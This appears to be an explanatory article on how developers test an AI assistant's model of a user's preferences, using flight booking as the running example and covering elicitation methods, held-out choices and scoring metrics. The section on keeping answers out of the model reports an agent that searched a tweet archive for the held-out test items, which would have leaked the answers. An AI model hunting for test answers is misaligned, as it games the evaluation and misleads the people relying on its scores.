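# Testing an AI assistant's model of a user's preferences against the user's stated choices

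## What an assistant's model of a user is, and what a test of it compares

An AI assistant that books a flight, fills a grocery basket or negotiates a phone contract for someone has to rank the options by what that person wants. The assistant's representation of what the person wants is called its preference model. It can be a short written profile ("hates early starts, travels light"). It can be a utility function, a formula that scores every option and is fitted to the user's past choices. It can also be a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, that receives data about the user in its input text. Developers and researchers usually test a preference model by checking whether it predicts what the user says they would choose.

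The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison, in which a particular person ranks X above Y. The need to compare makes the assistant's job hard, because a profile can correctly record that someone likes low fares and direct flights and still leave open which ticket to buy. Philosophers call a ranking by a single aspect, such as price, a partial preference, and a ranking that takes everything into account a total preference. The assistant needs the user's total preference because each ticket combines a price, a departure time and a layover.

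### Four choices about one flight

A user may always ask her assistant for the cheapest fare but often pay more to fly direct when she books for herself. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a similar case. A traveller tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, and the agent may then buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The traveller didn't rule that out and probably didn't realise they had to.

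In an invented example, the assistant's search finds three tickets: $310 with a nine-hour layover, $345 with a two-hour layover, and $420 direct. This example involves four different choices.

| Choice | Where it comes from | On this trip |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted choice | The option that the preference model ranks highest | Direct, $420, going by her past bookings |
| Stated choice | Her answer when someone asks | "The cheapest", $310 |
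| Actual choice | What she books when she will pay for the ticket and fly on it | Direct, $420 |
| Choice after informed reflection | What she would pick with full information and clear reasoning | Perhaps $345, once she notices that $35 removes seven hours of waiting |

The model makes one prediction, which is wrong when tested against her stated choice, right against her actual choice, and wrong against the choice in the last row.

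Nobody can observe that last choice directly, but a researcher can give the user more time, point out the ticket she scrolled past, let her revise, and record what she picks. Her pick is a reflective choice. It is imperfect evidence of what she would want under ideal conditions, because she may have had too little time or the explanation may have been slanted.

### Stated, revealed and idealised preferences

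The textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* sorts preferences into three categories, which correspond to the user's side of the table. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked. A revealed preference is what an observer infers from the person's behaviour. Someone who picks X when Y is also available has a revealed preference for X over Y. An idealised preference is what the person would want if they had suitable information and were not influenced by weakness of will, manipulation or the wording of the question. The textbook gives the example of a person who claims to prefer healthy food, never eats it, and would choose it if fully informed of the costs and benefits. This person's stated and idealised preferences are for healthy food, and their revealed preference is for unhealthy food.

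In that example, the person states their better judgement but acts on temptation, so their idealised preference agrees with what they say. With flights, it might instead agree with what the user does. On reflection, she might decide that the hours saved are worth $110 and that she said "cheapest" only out of habit, in which case her bookings were the better guide. The definitions allow an idealised preference to agree with a person's words, their actions, or neither. Philosophers have long disputed how to define the ideal conditions and whether each person has a single idealised preference.

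The formal definition of revealed preference shows how little one purchase establishes. Write $C(\mathcal{B})$ for whatever a person chooses from a set of options $\mathcal{B}$. The simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is then

$$X \succcurlyeq Y \iff X \in C(\mathcal{B}) \text{ and } Y \in \mathcal{B} \text{ for some set } \mathcal{B},$$

where $X \succcurlyeq Y$ means that X is at least as good as Y for that person. When the user takes the direct flight out of three, she ranks it at least level with each of the connecting flights. Her purchase gives no ranking of the two connecting flights against each other, and the assistant will need one as soon as the direct flight sells out.

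Asking her would fill that gap, but people may not report their preferences honestly, and the phrasing of a question can sway the answer, as *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out. According to the textbook, stated preferences are somewhat protected against weakness of will, because a person who answers from a distance feels less temptation. There is also disagreement about what an answer is evidence of. It can be treated as verbal behaviour, like any other behaviour, or as an introspective report by someone with privileged access to her own mind. A model that predicts the user's answers has predicted more of her behaviour on the first view, while on the second it has come closer to what she wants, provided that she reads herself correctly.

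### Gabriel's six targets

Which of these an assistant ought to serve is a further question. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, writing from the AI company DeepMind, distinguished six possible targets for alignment, that is, six answers to what an AI system should be doing for the person it serves. Applied to the flight, they come out roughly like this:

- Instructions: the agent does what the user tells it to do. It buys the $310 ticket, nine-hour wait included.
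- Expressed intentions: the agent does what she means. She presumably meant a low fare on a bearable trip, so $345.
- Revealed preferences: the agent does what her behaviour shows she prefers, and books direct.
- Ideal preferences, which the body of the paper calls informed preferences or desires: the agent does what she would want if she were rational and informed.
- Interest or well-being: the agent does what is objectively best for her. That might exclude a 5 a.m. departure after a night shift, even one she would happily take.
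- Values: the agent does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines it. The emissions of the flight could come in here.

Gabriel considers each target because of problems with the previous one. An agent that follows instructions literally can harm the user by giving her exactly what she asked for, as happened to King Midas. Intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Behaviour can reflect choices that hurt the chooser, preferences about how other people should live, and preferences that people have lowered because they have few opportunities. Using informed preferences removes many errors of fact and reasoning, but someone has to correct the observed preferences, so the method is no longer strictly empirical. A fully informed person can also still want something cruel. Even the user's interests do not settle what the agent may do, since stealing might be in her interest. Gabriel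 favours principles that combine several of the targets.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the same list to assistants. It describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, because they may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive (shrunk in the way just mentioned).

The list has no separate entry for stated choices. Gabriel's revealed preferences come from behaviour, not expressed opinion, so the answer to "which of these would you take?" seems to fall between an instruction and an expressed intention. A high score against such answers therefore bears most directly on the top of the list, and extending it to informed preferences or well-being takes further argument. That argument is easy to skip. According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), the AI literature often confuses the six targets, and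 the choice of learning method can determine which one is pursued. A developer can therefore pick a target without noticing. Inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the goals that would explain it, aims at revealed preferences, while a method that tries to strip out cognitive biases aims at something more like informed ones.

### The basic test

The tester first gathers some data about the user: past bookings, answers to questions, perhaps a paragraph she wrote about how she travels. From these data the tester builds the preference model. The tester then draws up new sets of options, asks the user which option she would take from each, and keeps her answers away from the model. These are the held-out choices. The model predicts a choice for every set, and the tester counts the agreements. With $n$ sets, and with $c_i$ for the user's choice from set $i$ and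 $\hat{c}_i$ for the prediction,

$$\text{match rate} = \frac{\text{number of sets where } \hat{c}_i = c_i}{n}.$$

Ellis and Huang use the term in this sense, for AI agents that work from a person's earlier choices or from written instructions. As a precaution, they did not let participants know, when they made the later choices, that these would serve as the benchmark, since people who know that may choose to match their earlier answers.

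The formula is the same whichever kind of choice stands in the place of $c_i$, but the score can change a great deal. Imagine 20 trips. Asked about them, the user picks the cheapest fare 16 times; when she books them, she buys the cheapest fare 9 times. A preference model consisting of the single rule "cheapest" has a match rate of 80% against her stated choices and 45% against her actual ones. Both figures are correct. A developer who reports only the 80% has described how the user talks about fares. (How good 80% is depends on what a crude guess would have scored, which is a problem of its own.)

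### What understanding would add to agreement

When most people say that an assistant understands them, they mean more than that its predictions match their choices. They also expect it to handle situations it has no record of, to know the reasons for their choices, and to foresee when they would change their minds. An assistant can have a high match rate on familiar options without doing any of this, so evidence that it understands its user must also cover these abilities.

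A record of past choices is a poor guide to unfamiliar situations. In the textbook's example, someone who likes ice cream for dessert does not want it at every meal. Similarly, someone who hikes in comfortable shoes may not want to wear them to a formal event. Gabriel adds that behaviour is informative only about choices people face in real life, which leaves out rare cases such as emergencies, where a mistake may matter most. If a user's history consists only of solo work trips, we can't predict what the model will do when she has to fly to a funeral with a baby, and testing it on more solo work trips would not expose the problem.

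A user's reasons are harder to identify. Suppose one preference model predicts that she flies direct whenever it costs less than $150 extra, and another predicts that she flies direct when she has a meeting the next morning. If the price gap has been that small on all of her work trips with an early meeting, and only on those trips, the two models have identical records. Their predictions differ when she plans a holiday and the direct flight costs $60 extra. Philosophers often treat partial preferences as a person's reasons for preferring one option to another, so a model that captured her reasons would include the right aspects of the ticket and give them roughly the right weights.

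One objection to this standard comes from some writers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, who deny that total preferences come from partial ones. They think people construct a preference when someone asks for it, and that the reasons they give are often rationalisations. If that is true of flights, the user's own explanation is a poor standard for judging the assistant's model. But the two models still make different predictions about the holiday, so her booking can distinguish between them without anyone asking her why.

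As for changes of mind, some of them follow from new beliefs, and for these there is a tidy account by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Let $U(X)$ measure how good X looks to a person given what she now believes. If she comes to accept a new fact $A$, her evaluation becomes

$$U_A(X) = U(A \cap X),$$

so she now values X as she previously valued X and $A$ together. Say the user has settled on the $345 ticket and does not know that a checked bag, which she needs, costs $90 extra on that fare and nothing on the direct flight. A model that meets the standard already ranks "the $345 ticket, with $90 for the bag" below the direct flight at $420, and so predicts the switch before anyone tells her. A model that has merely recorded her liking for short connections does not.

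Jeffrey's account keeps her underlying evaluations fixed, so it covers the bag fee but not a change of taste, such as tiring of a brand of mustard or of flying. Changes of taste look much harder to predict. But informed reflection consists in good part of learning facts, so a model that can predict how the bag fee would affect her choice can predict at least some of what she would want on reflection.

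### When the assistant does not ask

The accuracy of an assistant's model matters less when the assistant checks with the user before it acts. *Travelport, Mastercard complete live agentic flight booking* (The Paypers) describes an AI agent that searched for a flight, then paid for and ticketed it only after the customer had approved the booking and its price. The payment would not have gone through if the details had not matched the approval. With this check, a customer can read and reject a bad prediction in a minute. But the safeguard only compares the payment with what the customer approved, so it would allow the nine-hour layover if a hurried user had approved it.

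Many consumers already use agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots for tasks ranging from product research to purchases, according to the CBS News article *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. United announced its ban in November 2026, citing security, possible breaches of federal rules and the risk of "unintended purchases". Other companies are building such agents themselves. Booking.com's Lola, for example, can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants (Dent, 2026, *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent*).

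If an assistant buys without asking each time, it acts on its prediction of what the user would choose. Nobody collects a stated choice for that trip, so the user has to rely on whatever testing was done beforehand, and with a nonrefundable ticket she discovers an error only after paying for it. Negotiation makes this problem worse, because an assistant dealing with an airline over a cancelled flight may have seconds to decide whether she would take a voucher and a later departure, and it cannot put every counter-offer to her. Gabriel makes the general point that systems that work faster than people can direct them have to decide soundly by default, including in situations that nobody foresaw.

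## How an assistant learns one user's preferences

An assistant that buys without asking relies on the information it already has about the user. She may have written instructions ("cheapest fare, no overnight flights"). Her account may show the tickets she bought and, if the developer kept a record of them, the ones she passed over. The assistant may also have asked about her preferences in a questionnaire or conversation.

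A user's past bookings show only how she chose among the flights that airlines offered. Her instructions cover only what came to mind while she was writing, and even a sentence that seems clear can be ambiguous. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reader who says they enjoy tennis articles and may want either tournament news or help with their own serve. In an interview, the assistant can ask about such gaps, but this takes the user's time.

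Developers use these data in two ways. They can paste them as text into a language model's context, the input that the model reads before it answers. Nothing inside the model changes, and a new instruction takes effect at once. Or they can fit parameters, which are numbers such as a weight on price and a weight on stops, and adjust them until a formula reproduces the data. (Fine-tuning, which the PRISM-X study used for personalisation, adjusts the language model's own parameters.)

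Any of the inputs, including bookings and written requests, can be placed in the context as text or used in a formula. For example, *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) describes a flight-booking game in which an assistant estimates a user's weights on eight features from sentences such as "i need the flight that is the cheapest and has less stops". The method in *VISTA* (2026) turns a few survey answers into a short list of numbers that represents the user's values, then uses that list to steer a language model. Some methods do the reverse, turning fitted weights into words the user can read.

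### Fitting the Bradley–Terry model by hand

The usual way to get from choices to weights is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every option a utility $U$ and makes the probability of choosing $a$ over $b$ a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \sigma\big(U(a)-U(b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(a)-U(b))}}.$$

If two options have equal utility, the user chooses each with a probability of 50%. If one option's utility is higher by 1, the user chooses it with a probability of 73%, and a difference of 3 raises this to 95%. Under this model, mistakes therefore happen mostly when the two options are close in utility.

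For the flights, let $p$ be the price in hundreds of dollars and $s$ the number of stops, and write

$$U = -\alpha p - \beta s.$$

The assistant has to estimate $\alpha$, how much the user minds paying, and $\beta$, how much she minds stopping. Suppose it has four of her bookings. Each time she could fly direct or save $100 by taking one stop, and she flew direct three times out of four. The utility difference in favour of the direct flight is $\beta - \alpha$ in every case, so the probability of this record is

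$$L = \sigma(\beta-\alpha)^3\,\big[1-\sigma(\beta-\alpha)\big].$$

This is largest when $\sigma(\beta-\alpha) = 3/4$, which means $\beta - \alpha = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

These bookings determine only the difference between the two weights. A user who hardly cares about money ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 1.6$) fits the bookings exactly as well as a user who cares a great deal about both money and stops ($\alpha = 3$, $\beta = 4.1$). Yet if the direct flight costs $200 extra, the model gives the first user a 65% chance of taking it and the second a 13% chance.

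As long as each stop saves exactly $100, price and stops vary together, so even four thousand bookings would only determine $\beta - \alpha$. This is an example of a general result, that behaviour alone does not determine preferences. To estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately, the assistant needs a booking where a stop saves a different amount. Suppose it finds four more trips on which the direct flight cost $200 extra, and she took it once. The best fit now also requires $\beta - 2\alpha = -\ln 3$, and the two equations together give $\alpha \approx 2.20$ and $\beta \approx 3.30$. The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ is 1.5, so a stop bothers her as much as paying $150.

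The ratio of the weights shows how much a stop matters to her relative to price, and their size shows how consistently she follows them. If both weights were halved, avoiding a stop would still be worth $150 to her, but her predicted chance of flying direct when the direct flight costs $100 more would fall from 75% to 63%.

With more than two options, the probability of each one is its $e^{U}$ divided by the sum of $e^{U}$ over all of them. For the three tickets from the invented search, the fitted weights give the $420 direct flight 62%, the $310 ticket with the nine-hour layover 26%, and the $345 ticket with the two-hour layover 12%. The last figure looks too low for anyone who dislikes waiting in airports. The formula includes only price and stops, and both connecting tickets have one stop, so the seven hours saved don't affect the probabilities. Adding layover length would fix this if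 she has bookings in which layovers vary separately from price and stops.

A more basic weakness of the Bradley–Terry model is that it assumes people judge each option on its own, which they do not. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model of Preferential Choice* (De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical choice between trips to Paris and London, both with free coffee, where 70% of people prefer Paris. Nobody should want the same London trip without the coffee, but adding it as a third option can raise the share choosing London with coffee, say from 30% to 40%. The formula cannot reproduce this, because a new option can only take probability away from the existing ones. An airline could therefore change the user's choice by listing a pointless $450 direct flight beside the $420 one, and the fitted weights would not capture the effect.

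How much this matters in practice depends on the choices. De Peuter and colleagues compared the Bradley–Terry model with a model in which people compare options imperfectly, feature by feature. The second model reduced the negative log-likelihood, a measure of misfit, by about 6% for choices between hotels and about 1% for choices between hypothetical cars. The hotel sets had been designed to provoke context effects, so the reduction for an ordinary list of flights would probably be closer to the car figure.

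### Giving a language model the same bookings

A developer can instead paste the bookings into a language model's context and rely on the model to do something equivalent to the algebra. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They simulated 624 users, each with fixed weights on a flight's price, duration, departure time and number of stops. In each of five rounds, a language model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user chose. They compared the model with a small program, the Bayesian Assistant, which starts with all 624 sets of weights equally likely, rules out those that contradict a choice, and uses the average of the rest to recommend a flight.

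Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 Mini and six open models all did much worse than this program, and most of them hardly improved after the first round. Giving Gemma 2 9B thirty rounds instead of five made no difference. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, such models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. With 500 human participants in the user's role, the models did well from the start, because people's tastes in flights are fairly predictable, but again they didn't improve. They were predicting what travellers in general prefer, so they would misjudge the sort of user who pays extra to fly direct.

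Part of the trouble was in applying preferences rather than inferring them. When Qiu and colleagues asked a model to rate the user's liking for each feature from 1 to 5, then calculated a recommendation from those ratings, it was generally better than the model's direct recommendation. When they gave Gemma the Bayesian Assistant's estimate of the user's preferences, its direct recommendations stayed about as poor as before.

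Fine-tuning helped a good deal. Surprisingly, models trained to copy the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, many of them wrong in early rounds, did better than models trained on the users' true choices. Random errors didn't have this effect, so the benefit seems to come from seeing sensible guesses based on little evidence. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* by examining the trained models' internal activations. Training on guesses produced 84% agreement with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, compared with 69% for training on true choices and a third by chance. The model trained on true choices held more information about the user than its recommendations used, so a poor match rate doesn't prove that a model has failed to learn what the user wants.

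The human participants' choices were hard for every assistant to predict. Participants had rated their preferences beforehand, but their choices did not always follow those ratings. The Bayesian Assistant handles this inconsistency badly because a single careless booking makes it permanently discard the correct weights. The Bradley–Terry model treats the same booking as an unlikely event and shifts its weights only slightly.

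### Choosing the next question

The worked fit got its four extra bookings by luck. An assistant could instead ask the user about a pair of flights that separates the effect of price from the effect of stops. In active elicitation, the assistant chooses each question based on what it expects to learn from the answer.

A standard measure of this is expected information gain. Write $\theta$ for a candidate set of weights, $y$ for the answer to question $q$, and $H$ for the uncertainty in a prediction, measured in bits (1 for an even yes-or-no guess, 0 for certainty). Then

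$$\text{gain}(q) = H\big(P(y \mid q)\big) - \sum_{\theta} P(\theta)\, H\big(P(y \mid q, \theta)\big),$$

where $P(y \mid q)$ averages the predictions of all the candidates. A question scores highly when the candidates are each fairly sure of the answer but disagree about it.

Two candidate users fitted the first four bookings equally well, so we can treat them as equally likely. Asking again about a direct flight at $100 extra gains no information, because both candidates predict 75%. Asking about two direct flights that differ by $100 in price gains 0.13 bits, and asking about a direct flight at $200 extra gains 0.22 bits. The $200 question is more informative here because of how it sets price against a stop, although Qiu and colleagues correctly note that a choice between flights that differ in a single feature gives direct evidence about that feature.

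Language models made it possible to ask people about their preferences in ordinary words instead of showing them pairs of options. Li and colleagues introduced this approach, called generative active task elicitation (GATE), in 2023. They instructed GPT-4 to interview people in one of three ways: with invented examples to judge, with yes-or-no questions, or with open questions such as what hobbies they enjoy and why. GPT-4 then used the transcript to predict each person's answers to held-out cases. The 388 participants were divided among three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when stealing a loaf of bread is acceptable, and which email addresses a website should accept. Some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed.

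Predictions based on five minutes of answers to GPT-4's questions were better than those based on the written paragraph in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the measure also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in all three subjects, although the sample for the loaf of bread was too small to establish the difference. Participants generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing. For email addresses, predictions based on the paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. That result may be partly noise, but one participant wrote that an address should end in ".com or co.uk" and later accepted one ending in ".edu". This is the same problem as when a user says "cheapest" without having thought of a nine-hour layover.

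GATE relied on GPT-4 to choose its questions, whereas much of the later work chooses them by explicit calculation. *BED-LLM* (2025) selects questions by Bayesian experimental design, the theory behind the information-gain formula, and produced better film recommendations than prompting a model to ask good questions. PEBOL, an algorithm described in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025), uses Bayesian optimisation to guide what the language model asks. The method in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) first learns how preferences correlate across many users, so one answer from a new user also updates its estimates of preferences it has not asked about.

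VISTA scores a question by how much the answer would reveal about the choices the system will later have to predict, rather than about the user in general. Asking a user about bicycle fees is not worthwhile, for example, if she never travels with a bicycle. The number of questions is not fixed. VISTA stops when the best remaining question is expected to reveal only a small fraction of what the best question was expected to reveal at the start.

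Some of this evidence comes from simulated users. In BED-LLM, a language model played 200 users, each based on a paragraph describing their taste in films. *GUIDE* (Tiwari, 2026) tested a similar combination of conversation and Bayesian question selection on simulated investors choosing portfolios. Simulated users answer from a definite profile. A system that stops asking questions once it is confident could stop too early with real users, because they contradict themselves, as the ".edu" participant did.

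### Checking an inferred preference against more examples

An assistant can also test a conclusion before relying on it. If a user once took a 7 a.m. flight, the assistant may infer that she likes mornings, when in fact she took it because no other flight would get her to a wedding.

*PREDICT* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2024) builds a method around this kind of check. A language model first attempts the task using the preferences inferred so far. If the result differs from what the user did, the model revises the preferences to explain the difference and tries again, up to three times. It then splits compound preferences into parts, so that one wrong part does not cause the rest to be rejected. It compares each part with other examples from the same user and scores every example from −2 (strongly contradicts) to +2 (strongly confirms). The method drops a preference if its average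 score is below 0.25 and at least two examples have counted for or against it. For instance, if four of the user's other bookings score +1, −2, 0 and 0 for "likes mornings", the average is −0.25 and the method drops the preference.

This last check helped modestly. On a scale where 0 means the agent knows nothing about the user and 100 means it is given the user's true preferences, the check added 7.0 points when the agent collected objects in a small grid world, 5.2 when it wrote emails and 1.6 when it summarised articles. GPT-4o simulated the users in both writing tasks, and there was no human trial. Pasting the user's earlier texts into the context did about as well for emails and better for summaries, while combining the pasted texts with the checked preferences did best.

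Checking inferred preferences against the record rules out those the record contradicts, but it doesn't show which of two explanations is right when both fit equally well, as the $150 rule and the early-meeting rule did for the same work trips. To tell them apart, the assistant needs to see a new kind of trip or ask a well-chosen question.

### Written instructions or past choices?

Ellis and Huang compared these two inputs on the same people, using lotteries instead of flights. Participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a sure prize against a good chance of a larger one. They then wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them, with their choices on the screen and at least a minute to write. Finally, they chose from 13 new but similar pairs, which provided the held-out choices.

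Each participant's bonus came from one lottery, drawn at random from their own 13 later choices or from choices that AI agents had made for them, which gave participants a reason to take the study seriously. The held-out choices were therefore real rather than hypothetical, although each had only about a 2% chance of determining the bonus. The analysis covers 267 participants, after excluding six who wrote uninformative prompts and 23 who pasted text into theirs. Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the predictions.

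| What the predictor received | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, through a fitted expected-utility model | 75% |

The model in the last row is similar to the worked fit. It values each lottery by its probabilities and the person's risk aversion, which it estimates from the 13 choices, and it uses a logistic choice rule. Its lead over Claude reading the raw choices is small enough to be due to chance. Claude thus used past choices about as well as a standard economic formula, which is better than Qiu and colleagues' older models did with flights.

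The agent given a person's past choices was three percentage points more accurate than the one given a written prompt. The difference is statistically significant but small, about 0.4 of a choice per person over 13 lotteries. Most of the accuracy did not depend on information about the person, since Claude predicted 65% of the choices without any. The agent with past choices scored 99% on "easy" pairs, where nearly everyone would pick the same option, and about 70% on the others.

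Two past choices from the harder pairs raised the match rate as much as a written prompt did, but two from the easy pairs raised it only to 68%. The theory of active questioning predicts this, because an assistant learns little about a user from a choice that almost everyone makes the same way.

Ellis and Huang conclude that the prompts people wrote did worse because people have trouble putting their preferences into words. Their best evidence is the prompts that Claude wrote, which show that text can carry nearly all the information in the choices. Claude's prompts were also more than six times as long, averaging 1,546 characters against 239. A further test offers weaker support. People whose prompts resembled Claude's had a smaller gap between their two agents, but resemblance explained only about 1% of the variation in that gap. The results also depended on which model wrote the prompts.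 When Ellis and Huang repeated the study with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its prompts reached only 71%, no better than the human ones.

Results varied between subjects. Past choices gave better predictions for 46% of them, written prompts did for 28%, and the two tied for 27% (the figures are rounded). The advantage of past choices was largest for people who break the rules of expected-utility theory. For example, a person might choose a sure prize over an 80% chance of a larger one, but switch to the larger prize when the chances are 25% and 20%. The switch violates the theory because both chances have shrunk by the same factor. Among subjects who showed no such pattern, the two inputs did equally well. Each additional instance, up to four, was associated with a drop of 4.1 points for prompts and 2.6 for past choices. Perhaps the preferences of people who show the pattern take more words to describe.

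Subjects also had to pick which of the two agents would act for them. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the one that predicted them better, which is not reliably different from chance. 82% chose an agent that they expected to do at least as well as the other, but these expectations were often wrong. Some of the mistakes may be noise in the scoring, since a single lottery out of 13 could decide which agent counted as better. Even so, a user whose assistant lets her choose between "follow my instructions" and "learn from my bookings" may not know which serves her better.

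When an agent had both inputs, they disagreed in 25% of cases with Claude and 28% with GPT-5.4. Claude followed the written prompt in 67% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 in 49%. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' different training methods explain this gap, which is plausible but untested. The user who writes "cheapest" but books direct could therefore get a different ticket depending on which company's model her assistant runs on.

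Her case also falls outside the experiment's scope. Ellis and Huang leave to future work the settings where stated and revealed preferences diverge because of present bias (giving too much weight to what is immediate) or the wish to give a socially approved answer. They note that a person's true preferences may be unclear in such settings. With lotteries, they could treat the prompt as an incomplete description of the same preferences that the choices express. "Cheapest" may also be an incomplete description, or it may be a budget she keeps exceeding. If it is a budget, her past bookings would still predict her next one better than her instructions do, but an assistant that followed those bookings would keep overspending for her.

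## Scoring predictions against choices the model has not seen

A preference model can reproduce every booking in its data and still predict the next one badly. With eight bookings and a dozen features to weigh, some weighting of the features will usually fit all eight, perhaps by relying on a coincidence, such as the user having flown direct on Tuesdays. Testing the model on held-out choices reveals this problem, but only if the answers stay out of the model, and they can leak in several ways.

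### Keeping the answers out of the model

One safeguard is to split the data by date. In *Agentic Taste Modeling*, Alexandre tested whether AI agents could predict which books, films and other things five Twitter users would endorse in July 2024. The agents could search each user's tweets, but only up to June. One agent, running on GPT-5.4 mini, searched the archive for the ID numbers of the July tweets, which would have revealed who wrote them and given away the answers. It found nothing because the archive ended before those tweets were written.

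Splitting questionnaire data by date is not enough, because the same question can appear twice in different words. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built digital twins of 1,052 US adults. Each twin is a language model that receives data about a real person and answers as that person. Much of the data came from two-hour conversations with an AI voice interviewer. The main test was the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about politics, religion, family and work. Park and colleagues checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates, first with a language model and then by hand, and dropped 27 survey questions.

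Even after this screening, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten survey questions. Whether that matters depends on what the tester wants to claim. If a user has written "nothing before 8 a.m.", a correct prediction that she will refuse a 6 a.m. flight shows only that the model understood what she wrote.

A harder test uses a new kind of question. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people who already had digital twins to return for 19 new studies, and gave the twins the same questions. For the flight assistant, the equivalent is to build the model from work trips and test it on holiday trips.

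The test may also have appeared in a language model's training data. Psychology textbooks and websites describe the classic experiments and their results. Peng and colleagues found that twins strongly favoured a preselected option in a well-known experiment on defaults, but not in a new experiment on the same effect. The twins were probably repeating what the literature reports about people in general. New, unpublished questions are the best protection against this problem, and a user's most recent bookings serve the same purpose.

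### How close and in what order

The match rate counts only exact agreement. That suits the purchase of a single ticket, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it treats a prediction that is off by one the same as a prediction that is off by six. Several digital-twin studies therefore measure closeness instead. With $x_i$ for the person's answer and $\hat{x}_i$ for the prediction,

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } |x_i - \hat{x}_i|}{\text{range of the scale}}.$$

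If someone answers 5 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is $1 - 1/6$, or 0.833. For yes-or-no questions the formula reduces to the match rate.

This measure gives bad predictors high scores. If people's answers were spread evenly over a continuous scale, guessing at random would score 0.67 on average, and always guessing the midpoint would score 0.75. A score of "75% accuracy" therefore doesn't mean that three out of four choices were predicted correctly.

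An assistant often needs a whole ranking, since the user's favourite flight may sell out. Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of options, counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and the pairs that they put in opposite orders ($D$), and divides the difference by the number of pairs:

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for a perfect match, −1 for a complete reversal, and 0 on average for random rankings. Suppose the user ranks four flights and the model swaps the last two. Five of the six pairs agree, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$. Swapping the first two gives the same score but would make the assistant buy the wrong ticket, so testers often report both tau and how frequently the model's top choice matches the user's.

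### Whether the model's confidence is justified

None of these measures accounts for the probability the model assigned to each prediction. If two models both predict "direct" for each of ten trips, and the user flies direct on six of them, both have a match rate of 60%. But one model may have given "direct" a probability of 60% each time, and the other 98%. The first is well calibrated, meaning that outcomes it assigns a 60% probability happen about 60% of the time.

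The Brier score rewards calibration. It is the average squared gap between the probability $p_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. The calibrated model scores 0.24 and the overconfident one scores 0.38, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% every time.

Alexandre's agents had this fault at first. About 80% of the test items were things the user had not endorsed, so always answering "neutral" would have been right about 80% of the time. Every model initially did worse than that. Each also had a worse Brier score than a constant predictor, which gave every item the same probabilities, equal to the overall frequencies. An AI coding agent then read the logs, found that the predictor assigned high probabilities on weak evidence, and rewrote its instructions.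 After two rounds, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 85% accuracy, and its Brier score was a quarter better than the constant predictor's. The coding agent could see where earlier predictions had gone wrong, so some of this gain may come from tuning to this test.

### Correlation across questions and across people

Studies of digital twins also report correlations between predicted and actual answers, but "correlation" can refer to two very different calculations. In this invented example, four travellers rate how much various things matter to them on a scale from 1 to 7, and a model predicts that all four will give the average answer.

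| | Ann | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Prediction for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Short journey | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Free bag | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Lounge access | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Across questions, the correlation between each person's column and the last column is 0.92 for Ann, 0.75 for Ben, 0.94 for Chloe and 0.83 for Dev. These correlations are high only because all four people care more about price than about lounges, which anyone could have guessed.

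The correlation across people measures, for one question at a time, whether the people with higher answers also got higher predictions. Here everyone got the same prediction, so the correlation is undefined, and Peng and colleagues count it as zero. The model has no information about how Ann differs from Ben and gives the exact answer in only two of sixteen attempts, but its accuracy by the closeness formula is still 0.85.

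The same split appears in real data. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six language models as twins on 17 tasks, mostly classic experiments on judgement biases. Correlations were medium to large across questions but mostly below 0.30 across people. For about half the tasks, the correlations across people were no better than random answers would produce.

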